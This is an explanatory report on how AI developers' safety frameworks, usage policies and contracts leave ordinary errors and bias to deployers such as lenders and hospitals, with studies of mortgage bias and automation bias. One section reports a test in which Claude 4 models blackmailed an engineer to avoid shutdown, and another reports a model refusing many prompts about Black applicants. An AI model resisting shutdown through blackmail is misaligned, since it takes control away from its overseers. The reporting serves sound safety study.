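Finally, companies that use the same model can make the same mistakes. Suppose 500,000 creditworthy people each apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 2% of them. If the lenders' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three refuse the same person is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or eight in a million, so this would happen to about four people. If all three use the same model in the same way and it misreads the same payslips each time, it could happen to as many as 10,000. With real lenders the number will fall in between, because their data and cut-offs differ. But no lender can see the problem in its own records, because its error rate is 2% in both cases.

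### The case for a narrow scope

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the industry's reasons. The Forum's members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it was defending its own members' choices. It considers frameworks most useful for risks with four features: the model adds to the danger beyond what existing tools allow, the harm is severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it is fast or potentially irreversible. These features closely resemble OpenAI's criteria.

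The Forum argues that many developers already have policies for a broad range of risks, and that frameworks add a layer for the few that ordinary risk management may not handle. Ordinary risk management relies heavily on experience. For example, a lender that discovers a pattern of wrong refusals can correct its process and compensate people. But it would be unacceptable to wait for an engineered pandemic to learn how to prevent one. A developer may have no time to react, so it has to look for the danger in advance and be prepared to hold back the model.

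Proportionality is another reason. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the nuclear, financial and national security sectors also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. Britain's National Risk Register, for example, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds in damage. Developers have a limited number of specialists, and a team that had to examine every possible business error would have less time to examine the risks from weapons.

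The Forum also argues that countries broadly agree about extreme risks, while culture may shape how people see other risks from AI. That agreement makes it easier to set a common threshold for extreme risks. A developer can use the same threshold for nerve agents everywhere, but there is no comparable agreement about what makes a lending decision fair.

Developers of general-purpose models also don't know the details of each use, such as a lender's applicants, its cut-offs or how carefully its loan officers read. The Forum contrasts frontier models with nuclear power, which has a clearly defined purpose. The same error rate may be harmless in one process and disastrous in another. A developer that withheld a model because it misread 2% of payslips would also withhold it from people who wanted help with a poem, and from lenders that check every figure against tax records.

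This is a good argument against stopping a release over such errors, but a weaker one against measuring them. A developer can measure how often its model guesses, how accurately it reads common documents and whether an update has made either worse. It may also be the only party able to notice that the same fault is affecting many customers. Cohere's framework, which starts from how its business customers are likely to use its models, suggests that a developer can address such risks without knowing every customer's process.

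### The case against

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how much OpenAI's framework leaves out. The paper uses affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible for its users, to grade how strongly a policy directs people to act. For example, a policy may allow, request or demand an action.

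The researchers compared OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. They found that the framework requests systematic evaluation of some risks in three categories. It does not prioritise evaluation in the other 21, which include unfair discrimination, unequal performance across groups, false or misleading information, and overreliance on AI. These are among the main risks for a lender or hospital. The framework requests some research in three of the 21, including lack of capability or robustness, which is perhaps the category closest to ordinary error.

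The count of 21 is less damning than it sounds because it treats every category as equally important and covers only one document. In the researchers' terms, the framework still "allows" OpenAI to evaluate discrimination, and OpenAI does some of that work elsewhere. But the study establishes that a deployer can't infer anything about these risks from knowing that a model has passed through the framework.

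Coggins and colleagues also conclude that the framework does not require OpenAI to evaluate any risk, even those it prioritises. They note that OpenAI's chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without it. They wrote before California's SB 53 made large developers' frameworks binding, but the document OpenAI uses to comply with that law has no category for discrimination or ordinary error either.

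The frameworks may also miss some catastrophes. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) studied the first version of Anthropic's policy, which defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model. Kasirzadeh argued that several models could together create a danger that none posed alone, and that automation across many fields could build up to a catastrophe. A model might also contribute indirectly, through a long chain of events. Anthropic has since replaced that definition, but the point about accumulation applies to any framework that assesses one model at a time, and the twenty lenders are an example of the same problem on a small, financial scale.

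Kasirzadeh suggested simulating how models interact and tracing complex causal chains, but doubted how well the results would apply to the real world. Kasirzadeh also questioned the thresholds, because the companies gave no rigorous justification for setting them at a particular number of deaths or dollars. A company could raise a threshold to avoid stricter safeguards. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose its figures for that reason, but readers of the framework cannot check whether a lower figure would have been better.

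OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how much a framework's coverage depends on its criteria. The company's first framework included a threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. When OpenAI removed the category in 2025, Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society had to respond but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking the risk.

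OpenAI brought manipulation back only in the document it wrote to comply with AI laws, and its August 2026 plans gave no sign that it would add business errors to the Preparedness Framework. If a framework ever covers those errors, it will probably be because regulators required it.

Overall, the case for a narrow scope is convincing for decisions to halt a release, but it depends on some other arrangement to deal with harms below the frameworks' threshold. Developers say they have one. Anthropic writes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. OpenAI describes its framework as one part of a wider set of safety measures.

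### Do usage policies cover the rest?

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three parts. One prohibits certain uses for everyone, another sets requirements for uses with an elevated risk of harm to individuals, and a third gives guidelines for products such as chatbots and agents. Anthropic does not ban any industry outright, so lenders, hospitals and grid operators that follow the rules may use its models.

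According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the version that took effect on 12 November 2026 sets requirements for customers that use Claude for recommendations in certain fields. They must have a qualified person review those recommendations, disclose the use of AI and maintain independent safety controls. The fields include credit, insurance, medicine and access to healthcare, so the lender and the hospital both seem to be covered. The list also includes physical action, which could apply to a model that operates equipment in a power station. It is less clear that it would apply to one that only forecasts demand.

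Anthropic's high-risk requirements may have a large exception. In a 2025 update, Anthropic clarified that they applied when a model's output was "consumer-facing", not to dealings between businesses. If only a loan officer reads a model's recommendation, the lender could argue that the output isn't consumer-facing because the applicant never sees it. A hospital could make the same argument about a triage score that appears only on a nurse's screen. A deployer should check whether the November 2026 version keeps this limit before deciding whether the requirements apply.

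OpenAI and Google have set similar rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including credit, medicine and critical infrastructure. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 required human supervision for automated decisions that could seriously harm a person's rights in fields such as healthcare and finance. Google's wording covers a loan refusal more clearly than a blackout, which can harm thousands of people without any decision about their rights.

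These rules mostly require the customer to put a person in the process. They don't limit how often the model or the person may be wrong. Even if the lender in the example had a qualified officer review every recommendation and told every applicant about the AI, it could still wrongly refuse 10,000 people a year. It is hard to know whether the officer would catch many of the model's mistakes.

Enforcing the policy is harder still. Anthropic says its Safeguards Team does this through detection and monitoring, which can work well when the violation is visible in a request, as when someone asks for help with a weapon. But a request to assess a loan application looks the same whether an officer later studies the recommendation or approves it without reading it. That review takes place in the lender's own software, where the developer normally can't see it. A developer that discovers a violation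 can cut off the customer, but that doesn't help applicants the lender has already refused.

The usage policy therefore places a duty on the lender but gives the developer very little evidence about whether the lender has fulfilled it. The policy is useful as a minimum standard, since an auditor could reasonably ask a lender to show how it complies, and a lender with no human review would struggle to do so. But it is a rule for customers, and a developer can't use it to show that customers' processes are safe.

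### Bias and health tests in system cards

Developers test for some of the harms their frameworks omit, and system cards often contain the results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, included results from BBQ, a test of social bias, and HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

BBQ presents short stories about people from different social groups and asks a question about them. Some versions of a story leave out the answer. For example, a story might mention an older and a younger person, and the question might ask which of them is forgetful. The right response is that there isn't enough information, and a model that repeatedly picks the older person is relying on a stereotype. Other versions include the answer, which also tests whether a stereotype leads the model to ignore the facts.

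A good score shows that the model can avoid some obvious stereotypes in short English questions. The model may still summarise bank statements less well for people with several irregular jobs than for salaried workers. Such work may be more common in some ethnic groups than in others, so a lender relying on the summaries could refuse those groups more often even if the model never produced a stereotype.

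HealthBench uses 5,000 conversations about health and scores each reply against criteria written by doctors. GPT-5's reasoning version scored about 46% on a difficult subset. This is the share of available points its replies earned, not the share of patients it would treat correctly. A hospital can use HealthBench scores to compare two models for answering patients' questions. The scores are much less relevant to triage, where the model sees vital signs and a nurse's notes and has to rank patients against each other.

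The more important limitation is that the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards when a model reaches High in biology, but not when it scores poorly on bias or health. OpenAI may well delay or retrain such a model anyway, but a deployer would have to find the score and decide what to do about it.

### What the contract promises

Developers' standard contract terms have done little to fill this gap for deployers. Under the commercial terms it used in 2025, Anthropic did not promise that outputs would be accurate, and customers had to judge whether an output suited their purpose and whether a person should review it. In its business terms, OpenAI promised that the service would broadly match its documentation, but that promise did not cover any loan decision made with the service.

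Both companies also limited their liability, with some exceptions, to about what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. If the lender pays 50 cents in model fees for each of its 500,000 applications, or $250,000 a year, the most it could recover under such a cap is 0.5% of the $50 million its applicants lost. That money would go to the lender. The applicants have no contract with the developer, so any claims they have come from the law.

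Large banks and hospital groups can often negotiate better terms with the developer, such as a higher liability cap or a right to information about known faults. A small lender that buys a finished product has a contract with the integrator, so it would benefit from the developer's promises only if the integrator had received them and passed them on.

Contracts and product documentation also determine how much warning a deployer gets when a model changes. Developers commonly let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, which protects them from unexpected updates until the developer retires that version. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. A lender that keeps a set of past applications ready for testing could probably check the replacement in that time. A hospital that needs new clinical data and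 a committee's approval might need longer, and would then have to switch off its triage tool or use a model it had not finished testing.

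## Why can a safe model sit in an unsafe process?

A hospital can choose a model that does well on every test in its system card and still build a triage process that leaves heart attack patients waiting. The model may behave as its developer described, while the hospital's software sends it an incomplete record or a nurse stops checking its suggestions. Researchers disagree about how much of this harm a developer could prevent by improving the model.

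### Is safety a property of the model?

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying how and where people will use it. Its main example is phishing emails, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives. A model that refused to write any phishing email would therefore also have to refuse ordinary business emails.

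Narayanan and Kapoor made similar arguments about weapons and disinformation. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about laboratory work, so a model that never helped such a person would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A propagandist could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later. In each case the attacker can hide the purpose of the request. They concluded that most defences against misuse have to sit outside the model, as email scanners do. They made an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

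O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting. O'Keefe thought that choosing between the levels took skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either were unhelpful.

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and much of their disagreement depends on whether the model's input contains enough information to reveal the harm. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent usually reveals the harm, so training a model to refuse is worthwhile. But a request to summarise an applicant's finances contains nothing about the lender's cut-off for approving loans, so no training would let the model correct a bad cut-off.

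Narayanan and Kapoor were also writing mainly about misuse. They thought their argument applied less strongly to many other failures, including bias and accidents, and that studying models still made sense where people rely too much on flawed medical or legal advice. A lender therefore can't cite them as a reason to ignore the model's quality. If a developer trains a model to leave an illegible income field blank instead of guessing, every lender that uses it benefits. O'Keefe's position fits that case better, and it also fits a model that might deceive its users, because the danger comes from the model's own behaviour.

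Models have become much more capable since 2024, which strengthens the case for model-level measures against serious misuse. OpenAI has judged that GPT-6 Astra reaches its Critical level for cyberattacks, and refusing a request or restricting an account can now deny an attacker much more help. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommended using adversarial tests mainly as early warning of what attackers could soon do, and capability thresholds roughly serve that purpose. But they wanted third parties to lead those tests, because a developer has little reason to look hard for a danger it can't fix.

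### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers worked on a version of this problem long before language models existed. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" safety for the traditional approach, which dates from about 1950 and assesses a product where people will use it. "Upstream" safety is the newer work on general-purpose models, including developers' safety frameworks, and mostly examines what a model can do regardless of its application.

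The protections a humanoid robot needs depend on where it works. In a care home, the robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Engineers could not determine which protection to build by assessing the robot alone.

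Downstream analysis usually begins with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. In fault tree analysis, engineers work backwards from the hazard to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, they work forwards from the known ways a part can fail to the effects on the whole system. They then add protections so that no single fault can cause the hazard.

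These methods traditionally assumed that a system was safe if it worked as intended. Engineers had to question that assumption when they developed self-driving cars, and the car industry now has a standard on the safety of the intended function. The assumption can also fail in hospital triage. Suppose a hospital asks a model to rank patients by their risk of dying within a day, and the model does so perfectly. A patient who is unlikely to die, but will lose a leg without prompt surgery, goes to the back of the queue because the hospital asked for the wrong ranking.

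A developer would probably struggle to assess its model once for all uses. Car makers have a procedure for analysing a component apart from any particular vehicle, but McDermid and colleagues have found it difficult in practice. In one case they describe, a manufacturer might fit an electric motor to each wheel, only to the rear wheels, or in some other arrangement. Analysing every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing one real design, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

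The two fields also work with very different error rates. Safety engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours or operations, while in the evaluations McDermid and colleagues looked at, attempts to trick a model succeeded tens of percent of the time. They point out that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the context. It may matter little in a triage tool that only a few nurses can reach, but a great deal in a bank's public chatbot that can open customers' accounts.

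McDermid and colleagues would like downstream analysis to use developers' findings. Upstream research describes general ways models can go wrong, such as "distributional shift", in which the data a model meets differ from the data it learned from. An engineer would have to turn that into a specific question, such as whether a self-driving car trained on French roads would misread German signs. The researchers present this as work still to be done, so a hospital can't yet identify the hazards in its own triage directly from a developer's list of weaknesses.

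### Accidents in which every part works

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, presents her accident model, which treats safety as a problem of control. A system has to keep its behaviour within certain limits, and an accident happens when its controls fail to enforce them. This can happen because a part breaks, but also because parts that each meet their specification interact in a way that nobody planned for.

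One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in December 1999. The most probable explanation is that the software treated a false signal from sensors in the landing legs as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew the sensors might produce a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. The sensors behaved as expected and the software met its written requirements, which did not include ignoring an early signal.

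In this account, anyone or anything that controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, feedback and an accurate picture of the process. Accidents often happen when that picture no longer matches reality. People are controllers too. A nurse controls the order in which patients receive treatment, and managers control the nurse's working conditions through staffing and rules. In a triage process, the control loop might look like this.

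| Link in the loop | What passes along it | How it can fail while each part works as specified |
|---|---|---|
| Patient to software | Vital signs and the nurse's notes | The form has no field for a drug that keeps the patient's pulse low |
| Software to model | The patient's record and the hospital's triage rules | The software sends last year's rules |
| Model to software | A priority score | The score reflects risk over a day, but the software treats it as risk over the next hour |
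| Software to nurse | A ranked list | The list leaves out the model's comment that a reading is missing |
| Nurse to patient | Treatment, or a wait | The nurse has forty seconds per patient and accepts the ranking |
| Patient to management | Reports of delays and harm | A patient who gives up and goes to another hospital never appears in the reports |
| Management to software and staff | Cut-offs, staffing and training | Managers see shorter waits and cut the time for review |

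The last two links can undo the others over several months. Managers who see waiting times fall may reasonably conclude that the tool works and cut the number of nurses. The remaining nurses then have less time to question the tool's rankings, and urgent patients wait too long more often. If some of those patients go elsewhere, the hospital's reported results may keep improving.

Engineers can search a loop like this for problems with a hazard and operability study, a method McDermid and colleagues describe. A team takes each link in turn and asks what would happen if the expected item didn't arrive, arrived when it shouldn't, arrived in the wrong amount, or was replaced by something else. For the priority score, the team would ask what the nurse sees if no score arrives. If the software puts patients without a score at the bottom of the list, a short network fault could send a dying patient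 there.

Leveson's model helps people find where an accident could start, but it doesn't estimate how often accidents will happen. A hospital still needs data from its own process to know which of these faults matter most.

### Six ways a process can go wrong around a good model

Deployers often withhold context from a model by accident, as phishing attackers do on purpose. Suppose a patient with stomach pain has already come to the hospital twice that week. The nurse remembers, but the software sends the model only today's record. The model assigns the patient a low priority, which is reasonable given that record. A more capable model might request information about earlier visits, if the software allows it to.

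A change in the data can raise a model's error rate even when the model stays the same. For example, a model might misread 1% of payslips from salaried workers and 10% from people with irregular jobs. If one in ten of a lender's applicants has irregular work, the overall error rate is 1.9%. If the lender then advertises to delivery drivers and that share rises to four in ten, the error rate rises to 4.6%. A test from before the campaign would still give 1.9%.

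**Retrieval and tool errors.** Many products search a company's documents and add the results to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This can make answers more accurate, but a model that relies on an outdated document will give outdated answers. Tools can also introduce errors. If a hospital's laboratory system is slow to respond, the software connecting it to the model might return an empty list. The model may then report that the patient has no abnormal results, when the laboratory has not sent any results.

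**Wrong thresholds.** A grid operator might use a model to score alarms from 0 to 100 and show its staff only those above 80. One night, an overheating transformer scores 75, higher than 99% of that night's alarms. The model has ranked the alarm well, but the control room never sees it. Lowering the cut-off to 70 would show it, along with more false alarms that could distract staff from the next real one. The right cut-off depends on how many alarms the staff can handle and how much damage a missed one can do, and the model's developer doesn't know either.

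**Feedback loops.** A process can also produce data that seem to confirm its own mistakes. Patients given low priority wait longer, and staff measure their blood pressure less often while they wait, so their records contain fewer signs of serious illness. If the hospital later uses those records to adjust the tool, the tool may then rate similar patients as low risk.

A developer can improve a model and still make a process that uses it more dangerous, if the rest of the process depends on the old model's behaviour. Suppose a new model ranks patients more accurately but scores everyone about ten points lower. If the hospital keeps its cut-off of 70 for immediate treatment, urgent patients whom the old model scored at 75 will now score about 65 and have to wait.

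Some deployers try to catch such errors by having a second model check the first. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes. McDermid and colleagues warn of "common mode" failures, in which several parts of a system fail in the same way at the same time. Two models that learned from the same data will probably share some limitations, and so may two products built on the same model. A second model given the same input would not notice the missing visits or the outdated triage rules either.

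### Does good behaviour carry over?

Developers train models to be honest and to respect limits, but this training may not protect a deployer's process. A bank's or hospital's process will usually differ from the situations the developer trained on, and several studies from 2026 found that good behaviour sometimes does not carry over to a new setting.

In one fictional test, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this largely to a gap in training. Nearly all of the models' harmlessness training consisted of conversations. That had been good enough for a chatbot, but not for an agent that works by itself and uses tools such as email, as the model did in the test.

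The researchers then tried to correct the behaviour in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, all showing the AI behaving well. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on near-copies of the tests did not improve the results of separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues considered such training risky because it made the problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

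The team got better results by training the model to give people thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas, in ordinary conversations that looked nothing like the tests. This approach produced the same improvement on the tests with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on the broader assessment. Good behaviour can therefore carry over from chat to tool use, but whether it does depends heavily on the training, which a deployer can't inspect.

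OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a weaker effect from another method. OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, and another on the same number about AIs that chose badly. A third copy got neither set. All three then got the same reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good examples did best and the copy trained on bad examples did worst. These two copies scored about the same on most of the chat tests, and there was no significant difference among the three on tests of agents. OpenAI left out its usual safety training to isolate the effect, so these results do not show how a finished product would behave.

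Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, leads with the need to understand misbehaviour in current models. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

There is also evidence on the other side. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattering users. The best methods reduced the failures, including on a test the agents had not worked on, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure these failures, whereas the error that harms a lender's applicants may be one that nobody has yet built a test for.

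These studies all concern conduct such as deception or sabotage, and none measured how well a model reads payslips or ranks patients. They still give deployers good reason to test a model with their own tools, documents and instructions, because behaving well in a developer's chat tests is weak evidence that the model will behave well as an agent that can change records.

### Can a human reviewer catch the errors?

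Usage policies mostly respond to these problems by requiring human review. How much this protects people depends on how many of the model's mistakes the reviewer catches. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 urgent patients a month, and its model ranks 5% of them, or 50 patients, too low. If the nurse reviewing the rankings catches 90% of these mistakes, the process misses five patients, or 0.5% of the urgent patients. If the nurse usually defers to the model and catches only 30%, the process misses 35, or 3.5%.

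Both hospitals could accurately report that a qualified person reviews every recommendation. If nurses working without the model had missed 2% of urgent patients, the model would have made one hospital safer and the other more dangerous.

The nurse can also introduce errors. If the careful nurse wrongly lowers the priority of 2% of the 950 urgent patients the model ranked correctly, that adds 19 misses to the remaining five. The process then misses 24 urgent patients, or 2.4%.

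Catching 90% of the missed patients is harder than it sounds. Even if the model never ranks a non-urgent patient too high, the nurse has to look for 50 missed patients among the 9,050 ranked low, or one in 181. As the model improves, the nurse has less reason to expect a mistake.

| Share of urgent patients the model misses | Missed after a reviewer who catches 90% | Missed after a reviewer who catches 30% |
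|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

A hospital could replace its model with one that made a fifth as many mistakes and still miss more patients, 0.7% instead of 0.5%, if its nurses stopped looking carefully.

Experiments suggest that people do defer in this way. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students using the same gauges without it missed about 3%. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

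In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) randomly gave 181 professional recruiters AI systems of different quality to help them judge 44 job applications each. Recruiters with the better system spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the worse one.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform the person when the person was better than the AI, but to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. Most of these experiments involved simpler tasks and older systems than a hospital would today. A nurse with a real patient may well be more careful than a student in a simulation, but may also be much busier.

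Review is therefore most likely to help when the reviewer has information the model lacks. A nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, while a loan officer who reads only the model's summary has nothing to compare it with. The order of work also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose changes to meals with the help of an AI system. Designs that made people think before accepting the advice, for instance by having them decide first, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least.

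Reviewers also need enough time and the authority to overrule the model. A control-room operator with seconds to prevent a blackout may be able to do little more than approve the model's recommendation. A deployer can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by mixing cases with known errors into their work, as long as those errors resemble the ones the model makes. A nurse who is right about 90% of all patients might catch far less than 90% of the model's misses, because the patients the model gets wrong may also be harder for the nurse to assess.

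Reading the model's written reasoning only partly helps. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A loan officer could read a sensible explanation that leaves out whatever led to the model's recommendation.

Some financial regulators now doubt that human review deserves so much weight. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. For a bank, that could mean making a senior manager answer for the results of the whole lending process, including how often its reviewers catch mistakes. Accountability does not itself catch mistakes, but it gives the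 manager a reason to measure the catch rate and to change the process if the rate turns out to be 30%.

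## What must a lender check for itself?

A lender has to separately check each task it gives a language model, because a model that reads payslips accurately may still write misleading refusal letters. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) describes how such models can support lending without calculating the credit score. They can extract figures from tax forms, bank statements and payslips, point out missing information, summarise a file, draft memos on commercial loans and write plain-language explanations. A lender may also ask the model to recommend a decision, as in the loan example.

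### Reading and summarising the file

A small reading error can change the outcome for an applicant near a cut-off. Suppose someone earns $2,000 every two weeks, or about $4,333 a month, and pays $1,800 a month towards debts, which is 41.5% of income. If the model assumes the wages arrive twice a month, it calculates an income of $4,000 and a ratio of 45%. A lender with a limit of 43% would then refuse the loan.

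A lender can test whether a model's misreadings affect its decisions by using past files whose figures staff have checked by hand. It should count the misread fields, then rerun each decision with the model's figures and count how many outcomes change. Most errors may change nothing, but a rare type of error might turn an approval into a refusal every time it occurs. Separate results for each type of document and employment would show which applicants the errors affect.

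Summaries are harder to check because a file has no single correct summary. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studied hiring, where a model summarised résumés and the summaries influenced later scores. It reports that changing only the candidate's name altered some individual scores, even when the average gap between groups disappeared. If the same thing happened in lending, 30 applicants in 1,000 might lose a loan because of their names and another 30 might gain one. The lender would see no gap between groups, even though names had changed 60 decisions. The lender can find such cases by changing the name on a file, running it again and counting every decision that changes. It should also keep the summaries, because without them staff may be unable to trace a bad decision to a faulty summary.

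A model can also catch people's mistakes. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype that extracted rules from a lender's policy documents and checked applications against them. The prototype found policy exceptions and missing information that manual reviewers had overlooked. It could not replace a full manual review, because some rules depended on business judgement or on information in other systems.

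### The 2024 mortgage experiment

Researchers can test whether a model treats applicants differently by race by submitting the same application twice and changing only a detail that signals race. Bowen, Stein and colleagues used this method on mortgages in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024). They took 1,000 real applications from 2022, which lenders had reported under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and made six versions of each, labelling the applicant Black or white and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each of the 6,000 applications, and at what interest rate.

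GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have had the same effect. It also suggested interest rates that were 0.35 percentage points higher on average for Black applicants. The gaps were wider for riskier loans. For a Black applicant with a credit score of 654 and a loan of average size, the higher rate would have added about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

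The researchers repeated the test with eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. All eight suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. The approval results varied, and one small Meta model approved everyone. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered almost every prompt about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, often objecting to the mention of race. A lender that checked only the applications the model answered would miss this difference, and in a real process the refusals might delay Black applicants' loans.

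Lenders would rarely give a model an applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tested less direct signals of race. With names that most people associate with Black or white Americans, the approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the interest rate gap to 0.10 points. When they changed the applicant's city instead, the rate gap was 0.06 points and the approval gap was not statistically significant.

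*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, provides a rough comparison with existing lending. Applicants' risk factors explained most of the racial difference in refusals, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. Risk factors the researchers could not observe directly explained at least some of that gap. The 1.3-point gap from names alone is therefore about as large as the remaining gap in ordinary lending. The more widely quoted 8.5-point figure comes from a label that a lender would normally leave out.

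Bowen and colleagues also found an apparently simple remedy. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the rate gap fell by about 60%. Telling it to comply with fair-lending laws closed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

### Tests from 2026

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) had a language model decide on mortgage applications with Black and white names, then compared the model's decisions and its confidence in them for applicants with similar credit scores. The paper concluded that the decisions looked fair but bias remained inside the model. A lender that trained such a model further on its own loans would need to test it again.

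Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, found large gaps in some smaller open models. They paired each real application from a neighbourhood with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents with a copy placed in a mostly white neighbourhood with similar incomes in the same metropolitan area. Every fact about the applicant stayed the same. The study tested 8,373 pairs from five states on four models, using four versions of the instructions, which made 267,936 evaluations.

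Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version of an application significantly more often than the white-neighbourhood version in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications, against 34.0% of the white-neighbourhood copies. The researchers then tried instructions against bias, including an order to ignore neighbourhood characteristics and a prompt telling the model to act as a fair-lending examiner.

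| Model | Average refusal gap, ordinary instructions | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 5.6 points | 14.1 points |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 8.2 points | 9.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 4.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | Near zero | 1.8 points |

No instruction helped all four models. The instruction that worked for GPT-4 Turbo may therefore fail on another model, so a lender should test the exact wording of an instruction before relying on it.

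The study probably overstates the gaps a lender would see. The prompts included the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood, which a careful lender would remove, but left out credit scores and savings. With so little financial information, the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood. Real lenders had also refused every application in the sample, so the study provides little evidence about strong applicants. The researchers used a chat format that most of the models had not been trained on, which may have affected how well they followed the instructions.

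A bigger problem for a lender choosing a model today is that Agarwal and colleagues did not test any of the leading commercial models. The lender shouldn't assume either that those models still have the problem or that it has been fixed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) measured the racial gap in résumé screening separately for each of 14 models, and a lender would likewise need a separate result for each model it considers.

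### Why a system card can't settle the question

Even an excellent bias test in a system card would use different applicants from the lender's own, and the difference can matter a lot. Bowen and colleagues' estimates imply an approval gap of about 3 percentage points for applicants with a credit score of 790 and about 14 points for those with a score of 640. A single average from the developer could therefore overstate the model's bias at a lender whose customers mostly have excellent credit and understate it at one that specialises in weaker applicants.

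The developer also can't test the lender's instructions, its document formats or the rules that turn a recommendation into a decision. A two-point gap in the model's recommendations might disappear if the lender's software didn't use them for most applicants, or grow if the software automatically refused every doubtful case. So the lender has to run paired tests on the whole process before launch, and repeat them when it changes the model, the instructions or the cut-offs.

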